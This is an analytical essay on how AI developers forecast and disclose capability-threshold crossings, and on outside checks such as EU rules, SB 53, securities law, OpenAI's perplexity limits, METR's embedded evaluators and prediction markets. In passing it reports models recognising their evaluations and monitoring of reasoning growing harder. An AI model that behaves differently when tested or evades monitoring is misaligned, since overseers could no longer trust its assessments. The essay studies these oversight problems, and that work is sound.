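A forecast needs at least a probability and a date, and these become useful when there are several forecasts to compare. If a developer makes ten forecasts at 90% and nine come true, that result is almost ten times as likely for a developer whose 90% forecasts are right 90% of the time as for one whose 90% forecasts are right 60% of the time. If only six come true, the result is more than 20 times as likely for the second developer.

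The comparison works only if the developer publishes the forecasts it got wrong. A company that mentions only its successes will appear to have a perfect record whether it is right 60% or 90% of the time. Developers cross thresholds too rarely to build a record quickly, but they could forecast smaller events, such as the next model's score on a named test or the month a safeguard will be ready. A developer worried about helping its rivals could give sealed forecasts to an auditor and publish them after the deadline.

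The rule for deciding whether a forecast was correct has to be set before the forecast is made. It should specify the version of the threshold, whether internal models count, who judges, and what happens if nobody has run an adequate test by the deadline. Without that last provision, the developer can treat an untested model as one that did not cross, which makes a forecast of no crossing correct by default. The text should also include any choices the forecast depends on, such as a planned amount of computing power.

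Finally, a forecast is more credible when its public and private versions agree. The two versions of Anthropic's August risk report did not.

A forecast can have all these features and still be badly biased. The features make the error visible afterwards, which restrains a company only if it expects someone to check and cares about the result. Lawyers can also quote a precise forecast against the company, so developers are unlikely to volunteer one unless the law requires it, or at least doesn't penalize it.

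### Timeline estimates under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU comes closest to requiring threshold forecasts. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must sort each major risk into tiers based on what a model can do and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

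The measure includes several of the features that make a forecast credible. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the company's model can do, so there is always a tier left to forecast. The estimate concerns when a company will "have" a model, which seems to include models it never releases. Signatories must use their best efforts to gather information for these estimates after a model goes on sale.

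Under the Code, a company that can reasonably foresee that a model's risk will soon become unacceptable must act before proceeding. When it judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that allows for the limits of its assessments, including, for example, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A developer with a history of underestimating its models should therefore leave a wider margin.

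The main weakness is that companies still define their own tiers. They may also base their estimates partly on forecasts made jointly with other developers. Joint forecasts should reduce the effect of one company's motives, but they could also hide that one company expects to cross a threshold much sooner than the rest. The Code treats information about future developments as subject to change, so a company that misses its estimate hasn't necessarily broken a promise.

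There is little public evidence of how signatories have complied with this measure. They must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks within five business days of confirming them, so the office may hold unpublished estimates, and developers' vague public forecasts don't prove that they have ignored the rule. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories (European Commission, *GPAI code of practice*, 2025). Safety and security were on the agenda at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026 (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, 2026).

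It is also uncertain how well the office can judge the estimates it receives. When the Commission published the final Code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that nobody at the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended a technical foresight unit to do this. Without one, the office could check that a company had submitted an estimate but would struggle to tell whether it was reasonable.

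The simplest improvement would be for the office to publish the estimates, with trade secrets removed, after the forecast dates have passed. Publication would do companies little harm by then, and the public could finally check how accurate the estimates were.

### California's ban on false statements

Forecasts are voluntary in California, but Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The section exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

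"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An analysis for the California Assembly explains that the harm must also come about in one of a few ways, including when a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

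Faster AI research isn't on the law's list of dangers. A company that misled the public about how much AI was speeding up its work would break this part of the law only if it also misled people about one of the listed dangers, how it manages them, or its compliance with its framework. A lawyer could probably argue that falsely denying that a model has crossed a threshold misleads people in one of these ways, because the threshold is part of the framework. That argument would be harder to make about a vague forecast that the company could defend as reasonable at the time.

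The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation for a large developer. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The company would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a state lawsuit than about the fine.

A ban on false statements can also encourage silence. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post, worried that companies would find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk, especially when their view differed from prevailing opinion. The concern is reasonable for interviews and blog posts, where nobody has to volunteer a forecast. It applies less to formal reporting, since the same law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models,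 by default every three months. These summaries could be valuable because they cover models the public can't try, though their readers are state officials.

### Forecasts in a prospectus

Securities law has stronger penalties, but a *safe harbour* rule can protect American companies that already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the plaintiff can't prove that an executive who made or approved the statement knew it was false or misleading.

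The statutory safe harbour excludes forward-looking statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), and it protects only companies that were already subject to SEC reporting when they made the statement. Anthropic's forecasts in its prospectus therefore had no statutory protection. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

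A company in this position can still rely on a judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". Courts may dismiss a claim over a forecast if enough cautionary language surrounded it and the company did not intend to deceive. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable, describes the doctrine as an important defence when the safe harbour is unavailable, though the standard varies between courts.

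A company selling shares for the first time has a strong reason to warn investors about every possible risk. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's 335-page filing has 93 pages of risk factors. SpaceX, which also builds AI models, had 38 pages in a document of more than 250. An IPO specialist quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* said such long lists are common.

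Companies often have reason to warn of a crossing in a prospectus even when none is coming, so a warning is weaker evidence than it looks and an omission is stronger. In a hypothetical case, a company has a 95% chance of including a warning if a crossing is coming and a 70% chance if it isn't. A reader who put the probability of a crossing at 30% should raise it only to 37% after seeing the warning, but lower it to 7% if the warning is missing.

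Some of Anthropic's disclosures are too specific to dismiss as routine. It added the sentence about the AI research threshold a week after filing the prospectus publicly, which few companies would do without a reason. It also warned that its models may recognise its evaluations, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It said, too, that it may discover some abilities only after releasing a model. Readers should take these admissions into account when weighing any future finding by Anthropic that a model has not crossed a threshold.

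The prospectus also helps predict Anthropic's choices. Wang and Soni report that the company described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company also told investors that its call to pace the frontier did not describe its own development or release plans. An outsider estimating how likely Anthropic is to pause on its own should give these statements more weight than Amodei's essay, because the company would face lawsuits if it misled investors about its plans.

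Amanda Rose, a law professor, argued in a letter to the SEC that in practice the IPO exclusion stops management from making nearly all public projections around a first offering, which harms reasonable investors. An AI developer facing this risk will prefer "may imminently" to "60% by January", even if it has calculated the probability.

The safe harbour protects many of the forecasts a company makes after going public, which lowers the legal risk of making them. It applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act. Its definition of a forward-looking statement covers plans for future products, which would probably include a target such as OpenAI's automated researcher, but a prediction that a model will gain a dangerous ability fits less clearly. The safe harbour doesn't cover a denial that a current model has crossed a threshold, because that is a statement about the present.

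The rules may change. The SEC has asked for comments on modernising the IPO process, according to Mondaq's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026), and A&O Shearman expects final versions of some of the SEC's other reforms in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026). The SEC already has the power to extend exemptions for forward-looking statements. Extending the safe harbour to IPOs would probably lead companies to publish more numerical forecasts, but investors would have less recourse when a company exaggerated.

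### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed replacing some of this argument with a measurement. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on 22 November 2026, argues for shared limits on AI development tied partly to perplexity. Developers would agree not to exceed a given level until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

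Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own computer code after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

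| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a recent model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The percentages are geometric means calculated from OpenAI's figures. They show that a small change in prediction can accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

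A limit of this kind would reduce a developer's control over definitions, because 0.71 is plainly above 0.70, while people can disagree about whether a model has attacked "many" hardened systems. Perplexity is also much easier to forecast than danger. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss, which is the same quantity in different units, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It would be reasonable to expect a developer to give a probability and a date for reaching 0.70.

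Nobody knows what a model at 0.70 will be able to do. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but writes that he doesn't know what they will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also acknowledges that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at the earlier levels. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, claims that nobody on Earth had predicted them. A company could therefore tell when it had reached a perplexity limit, but not whether the limit was in the right place. The limit could stop a harmless model or permit one that could already break into a power grid.

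Perplexity can miss large gains in capability. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own data show that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although they are almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI taught its models to reason through problems step by step, which made them far more capable without improving their prediction of text. If governments had set a perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made all of that progress. A company that reached a future limit could likewise shift its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning and keep advancing.

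Pachocki acknowledges this problem and proposes using other measurements as well. He also notes that perplexity has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and that the floor is unknown. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability, so the steps between successive limits would have to shrink by an amount nobody can yet calculate.

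Companies' scores can be compared, but it is difficult because they train on different data and divide text into different tokens, both of which affect the score. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation data, dividing the text the same way. It reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, suggested that other companies might need to measure prediction per byte of text instead of per token. They would also need a shared test set that no developer could train on, so someone other than a developer would probably have to hold it.

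Publishing the figures was a better sign of OpenAI's sincerity than proposing the limits, because it gave competitors information that laboratories usually keep secret, while the proposal binds nobody until others agree. But publishing them also advertised how quickly OpenAI's models are improving, and shared limits would help OpenAI by restraining its rivals.

Anthropic had not published comparable figures by late November. Its silence would be a sign that it has something to hide under Milgrom's argument, but it had a plausible legal reason to wait. thezvi notes that it was in a quiet period after its IPO until 14 December, and that investors might ask why such an important number was missing from the prospectus. If Anthropic stays silent long after that date, the quiet period will no longer explain it, though fear of lawsuits and a wish to protect trade secrets still might.

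The milestone is the least developed part of the plan. OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor a model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. Pachocki's example is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. But the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as Reuters noted in a report relayed by IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). If each company decided whether its own monitoring was good enough, it would decide when to pass a limit, much as it now decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

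## What independent forecasters and assessors can add

An outside forecast can avoid some of the problems with a developer's own, but people mean several things by "independent". An ideal outsider has no control over whether or when a model crosses a threshold, no stake in the answer, and no funding from the developer. They can see the developer's private evidence and publish their conclusions. To settle the question as well as comment on it, they also need the authority to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Nobody outside the leading developers meets all these conditions, and outsiders often have to compromise on one to meet another.

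Independent forecasters and assessors usually give up some freedom to publish in exchange for access. Anyone without access can still publish a forecast of Anthropic's next threshold determination, but they see only what Anthropic has released. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators.

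| Outsider | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| User of a public forecasting site | Whatever the company has released | Anything |
| First-level evaluator, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second-level evaluator | More private information | Findings, without approval but subject to redactions |
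| Third-level evaluator, such as METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Much the same as at the second level |

First-level evaluators get the least access and the least freedom to publish, so more access doesn't always mean less freedom. But even METR is less free to publish than someone with no inside information.

In October 2026 six METR employees moved into Anthropic with company hardware and office space, but without access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions on risk, so the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) is right in that respect that the company can't silence them. Anthropic can still require redactions, though METR may challenge them publicly. Redactions had removed most of the best evidence from METR's study of the company's speed-up,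 which METR did under a separate arrangement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models during that study.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a reasonable standard, under which independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to financial independence, since it accepts free use of the companies' models but no payment. Operational independence is harder to achieve. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. METR needed the developer's cooperation every time it evaluated a closed model, the kind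 most likely to cross a threshold first.

An evaluator in this position may worry about losing access to the next model if it criticises the current one. METR publicly complained that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, which suggests that this worry has not stopped METR from speaking out. A smaller or newer organisation might be more cautious, especially since developers choose their own evaluators.

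Funding is also a problem for larger firms. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits if people consider the technology safe enough to buy. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or report.

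### The case for outside forecasts

The argument for relying on outside forecasters is that a developer's interests and its control over its models may skew its forecasts, while outsiders with no control and no stake have less reason to skew theirs. If those outsiders also know enough to forecast well, and readers can check their past forecasts, then readers should give their numbers considerable weight, perhaps more than the developer's.

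Developers have a reason to skew their forecasts, and so do outsiders, though their reasons are weaker. A commentator who has warned for years that AI will advance quickly, or who has dismissed such warnings, would like to be right. Outside forecasters are also easier to check than developers, because many of them give a probability and a date.

The main objection is that outsiders don't know enough. They can't see unreleased models, training plans or most test results, and they have often been slow to notice what developers already knew. If ignorance makes outsiders' forecasts less accurate than bias makes the developer's, the outsiders' honesty is little help.

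The expected squared error of a forecast is the square of its bias plus the variance of its random error. For example, a developer who knows the true chance of a crossing but reports a number that is off by 0.2 would have an expected squared error of 0.04, while an outsider with no bias but a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 would have one of 0.09.

Developer: 0.2² = 0.04

Outsider: 0.3² = 0.09

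The biased developer is more accurate here. The outsider does better only if their typical error is below 0.2.

Asking more outsiders helps only to a limited extent, because they read the same published material and so make many of the same mistakes. Averaging their forecasts can't correct errors that come from lacking information none of them has. If half the variance in their errors is shared, averaging 400 forecasts reduces the expected squared error only from 0.09 to about 0.045, which is still higher than the developer's.

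Readers can also combine the two forecasts. If they knew how large each error tended to be, but not which way the developer leaned, the best weighting would be about 30% for the single outsider and 70% for the developer. The expected squared error would fall to about 0.028, lower than for either forecast alone. An outside forecast can therefore be useful even when it is the less accurate of the two.

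### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

Google DeepMind sought outside forecasts early on. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and reasoning about themselves. They also commissioned professional forecasters to predict when models would reach stronger levels on such tests. The forecasters' median dates ranged from about 2025 to 2029.

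Later announcements give only a rough check on these dates, because developers have since changed their tests. In cybersecurity, a Google model set off the company's early warning alert in 2025, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026. Both events fall within the range. But the range spans about five years and covers several different abilities, so events like these were likely to fall within it, and it would have been little help in deciding when to have safeguards ready.

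The AI 2025 survey asked more precise questions, including whether, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would raise the risk levels it reported for its own models. OpenAI was then using the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which had four levels from low to critical. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later published the results.

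| Category | Change in question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The three median forecasts with known outcomes have an average Brier loss of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, and the result doesn't show that outsiders can predict a developer's determinations.

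Even this score depends on a disputed ruling. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025 and no longer tracked the weapons category in the same way, so the following month Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare that question ambiguous. But Epoch AI lists the outcome as "Yes", judging that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old definition. Without the weapons question, the average loss falls to 0.14, which looks respectable. OpenAI's change of framework, over which the forecasters had no influence, voided one of their four forecasts and left the meaning of another open to argument.

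Forecasters got the weapons question wrong mainly because they doubted that a model could give novices meaningful help. Many argued that models would struggle to devise new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. But the old definition also counted help for people with basic training, so a model could meet it without devising a new threat.

### When correcting for bias makes a forecast worse

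The same participants were good at predicting most test scores. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The forecasts were somewhat too high for one programming test and too low for a test of computer use. Their largest error was on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. They predicted that the best score would rise from 35% to 62% by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%.

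Judging from the few dozen participants who explained their answers, one reason for the miss is that many expected developers not to report high scores. They reasoned that a high score would suggest a dangerous ability to carry out cyberattacks and bring unwelcome scrutiny. Epoch AI concluded that they had overestimated this reluctance.

The incentive they described is real, and it resembles a developer's reasons for understating a crossing. But Cybench scores also help sell a model to security teams, and publishing one doesn't oblige a developer to do anything. The participants knew that developers had a motive not to publish and seem to have assumed that developers would act on it. Anyone who adjusts a developer's forecast for bias could make the same mistake, and would do better to look at what the developer has published in similar circumstances.

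Participants were also working from an old score. The organisers told them the record was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. If participants had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have predicted 72%, and their error would have been half as large. OpenAI was not withholding the higher score, which was in a government evaluation.

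FrontierMath gives a clearer example of what outsiders lack. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and reported a score of about 24% where the previous record was 2%. That was already above the median score that earlier participants had predicted for the end of 2025, a year later. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher numbers. The median for the whole survey was 40%, and the final score was 40.7%. Outsiders could extrapolate well once they had seen o3, but OpenAI had known about it before they did. (OpenAI had also commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch AI and could see most of its problems, a reminder that the people who build outside tests sometimes work for the developers too.)

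The participants weren't a neutral sample of the public. Most had heard of the survey through the organisers' newsletter or posts on X, and half of them expected machines that could do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. Yet they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the outcome was $30.4 billion. Lowering their revenue forecast to correct for suspected hype would have made it less accurate.

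### Test scores and laboratory skill

Forecasts about biology have gone wrong in both directions. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading general forecasters. One question was when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

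Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched a team of top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most participants had expected this to happen after 2030. Most plans for safeguards would fail if they relied on a forecast that was at least five years too late.

The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model could match the top virologists on the test. Anyone planning around the experts' forecasts of when that would happen would therefore have used the lower figure until about 2030, even though the experts' own risk estimates supported using the higher one in 2025.

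The next study found the opposite error. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 novices for an eight-week randomised laboratory trial. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use language models, some with biosecurity safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete three tasks that matter for reconstructing a virus.

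| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models gave no measurable help. The superforecasters came closest to predicting this and the virologists were furthest off, though the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. Perhaps virologists have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

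The actual percentages correspond to about five successful novices in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and it tested models from mid-2025. Even so, the forecast of 27% was far from the actual result.

Models excelled on a written test sooner than forecasters in these two studies expected, but helped beginners with lab work less than expected. A capability threshold for novices concerns that practical help, while the quick tests mostly measure something closer to written test performance. An outsider who predicts early crossings from test scores might therefore correctly predict the developer's announcement but overestimate how much the model helps novices.

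A forecast from 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell whether such predictions came true. *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post published after GPT-5's release, estimated that models would be able to help novices acquire and use known biological weapons by late 2025, and help experts develop new ones by late 2026. Epoch AI's judgement about GPT-5.2 supports the first date. The Active Site trial gives a reason to doubt it, although the trial tested earlier models.

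The post also cites forecasting platforms, whose users gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would report a high score for weapons by the end of 2025, more than double the survey's 30%. They gave only a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce that one of its systems was ASL-3 by then, although Anthropic had activated ASL-3 safeguards months earlier. The figure was probably low because users were unsure whether a precautionary designation would count.

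### How far outsiders depend on inside evidence

METR's November assessment of Anthropic changed many outside forecasts at once. After reading it, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, moved his median forecast for an AI system able to take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of progress accelerating as it did at only about 4%, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The group called the assessment the biggest single influence on its new forecasts.

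Forecasters should change their minds on good evidence, but these forecasts now rely on METR's estimate, so they are no longer an independent check on it. If METR's figure of 1.9 is too high, the forecasts that used it are probably too early. A reader who counted METR and three outside forecasters as four sources would be counting much of the same evidence four times. Anthropic's redactions make this worse, because none of these forecasters could examine the hidden evidence and reach a different view of it.

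Mowshowitz complained instead that people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration all along. He thought outsiders discounted the companies' statements too heavily and then accepted the same message from METR. Outsiders had some reason to wait, since the companies gain from such statements. But if he is right, METR mainly helped by making inside information believable, which would be valuable even if METR discovered nothing that Anthropic's researchers didn't already know.

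### What governments' budget forecasts show

Governments have the same conflict of interest when they forecast their own budgets. A finance minister who predicts strong growth can promise more spending without admitting to a larger deficit, and the minister's policies affect the result. Governments have made such forecasts for decades, and some countries have assigned part of the forecasting to outsiders.

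Jeffrey Frankel examined forecasts from 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). On average, governments overestimated economic growth by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. They overestimated their budget balances by 0.2% of national output one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was larger during booms and larger still for countries subject to the euro area's limits on deficits, perhaps because an optimistic forecast let a government appear to comply without cutting anything.

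In *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013), Frankel and Jesse Schreger found that eurozone governments with deficits above the limit of 3% of national output tended to forecast a rapid improvement that didn't arrive. A threshold with consequences seems to have made forecasts worse for the countries that had crossed it. The bias was smaller where an independent institution supplied the budget forecasts.

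Chile was the exception in the 2011 paper. Its official forecasts were not too optimistic on average, and the government ran surpluses when copper was expensive. Chile's fiscal rule bases spending on the revenue the government would collect in normal times. Two panels of outside experts judge what is normal, one for the price of copper, Chile's main export, and one for the economy's underlying output. Frankel gave more credit to the panels than to the rule itself, because a government that judged for itself could have declared every boom normal.

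*Independent Fiscal Councils* (2019), by Roel Beetsma and colleagues, similarly found that countries with these councils had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. Some of the difference may be due to selection, since a government that already wants honest budgets is more likely to create a council. Independent forecasters also make ordinary mistakes. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, set up in 2010, repeatedly forecast a recovery in productivity growth that didn't happen.

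The comparison is encouraging for outside assessment of AI, with two reservations. First, statisticians publish a country's growth and deficit every year, even when the government dislikes the figures, while a model may cross a threshold without anyone announcing or even noticing it. Second, the British office has a legal right to the government information it needs, while METR sees what Anthropic agrees to show it. The best evidence from public finance is therefore about outsiders who don't have to negotiate for access.

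### Public forecasts and prediction markets

A developer has causal control over a crossing, control of the evidence and control of the definition. Outside arrangements remove different parts of this.

| Arrangement | Causal control | Control of evidence | Control of definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public forecasting panel | Stays with the developer | Stays with the developer | Stays with the developer, though the panel words its own questions |
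| Prediction market | Stays with the developer, and staff may profit from it | Mostly stays, though trades can reveal private information | Stays with the developer, though the market words its own questions |
| Embedded assessors | Stays with the developer | Partly removed | Stays with the developer |
| Outside determination | Stays with the developer | Stays unless the panel can order tests | Mostly removed |

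Members of a public forecasting panel lack the developer's motive to change the event being forecast, but the developer can still change it. Their forecasts can still be informative about a developer's conduct. On the forecasting site Metaculus, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was "No" for all three. On a later question, the site's forecasters gave a 0.1% chance that any of them would announce a halt to all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. OpenAI's pauses came in the second half of 2026, so a low forecast for one year would have been a poor guide to the next.

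Forecasting panels can write a better question than the developer's threshold, but they then have to decide whether the developer's announcements satisfy it. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, gave a 78% chance that Anthropic would make a formal determination about one of its next-level thresholds, or activate equivalent safeguards, before 21 May 2027. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic had already stated in a 10 November 2026 filing that it met the AI research threshold. FutureSearch didn't count this statement because it was about the company as a whole and relied on expected progress, while the question required a named model or new safeguards.

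Much of the 78% is therefore a prediction about wording. FutureSearch expected Anthropic to document new safeguards in a risk report due around February, but warned that managers might call them "policy updates" instead. Someone worried about automated research wants to know what Anthropic's models can do and how well the company controls them, and might learn little about either from how this question resolves.

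Prediction markets pay traders for being right, so they can reveal information that a panel would miss. The developer's own staff would be the best-informed traders on a threshold. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). The markets predicted business outcomes better than the companies' experts did, with up to 25% less squared error. Google's markets were biased towards outcomes that were good for Google, but experienced traders bet against this bias and it shrank over time.

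An AI developer could run a prediction market among its employees on when its models will cross its capability thresholds, and show the prices to an auditor. The prices would probably be a better forecast than an executive's opinion, though employees might trade cautiously if they thought a price could delay a release.

Public markets raise a harder problem, because staff can also influence the outcome being traded. The invented company from earlier has a 38% chance of declaring a crossing by the deadline, or 24% if it tests late. A contract that pays $1 if there is no declaration by then should cost about 62 cents. An employee who schedules the tests could buy the contract and then postpone the tests, raising its expected value to 76 cents, for an expected profit of 23%. Banning staff from trading removes this temptation, but it also excludes the people whose knowledge would have made the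 price informative.

Trades can also leak secrets, which gives companies another reason for a ban. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on outside prediction markets. A market that relies on staff breaking their contracts is a poor basis for safety policy. If outsiders need the information, requiring the developer to disclose it would be simpler.

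### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors mainly reduce a developer's control over the evidence. They can ask employees about unreported results and notice when a test is delayed by a month. They can also compare what a company tells the public with what it writes privately, as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

Outside assessors could also improve the forecasts. If Anthropic let METR see its training and testing plans, METR could publish the probability that a model would cross a threshold by a given date without revealing those plans. That would give outside forecasters better evidence than published benchmark scores. METR would have to avoid advising Anthropic on when to train or test, because such advice would give it some control over the event it was forecasting.

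Assessors who work beside a company's staff for months may come to trust them more than the evidence justifies, or hesitate to embarrass them. Rotating assessors would reduce this risk but lose some of their experience. Having two organisations assess the same developer would also help, if each made its estimate before seeing the other's.

Assessors can say that a threshold appears to have been crossed, but the developer can disagree and carry on. METR's view that Anthropic's mid-July models might have crossed the early warning threshold had no formal effect.

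### Letting an outside panel decide

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can match people at most economically valuable work. Under the companies' earlier contract, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide that it had. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue would continue until the panel verified that AGI had been achieved.

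OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so neither could trust the other to apply a vague definition. Microsoft had enough bargaining power to insist on an independent assessor. The public has a similar interest in how developers judge dangerous capabilities, but it has no contract with them through which to demand one.

The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it guarded against a premature declaration. With a dangerous capability, the greater worry is that the developer stays silent, and a panel that has to wait for a declaration can't prevent that.

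The companies renegotiated the arrangement in April 2026, and OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 regardless of its technological progress. That removed the main financial reason for having a panel. It also shows the weakness of an outside assessor that exists only by agreement between companies, since those companies can also agree to do without it.

To avoid this, a panel for dangerous capabilities would need a legal basis and the power to see internal models and order tests. It would still be slower than the company's own staff and know less about the models. It could also mistakenly halt a harmless model or reassure people about a dangerous one.

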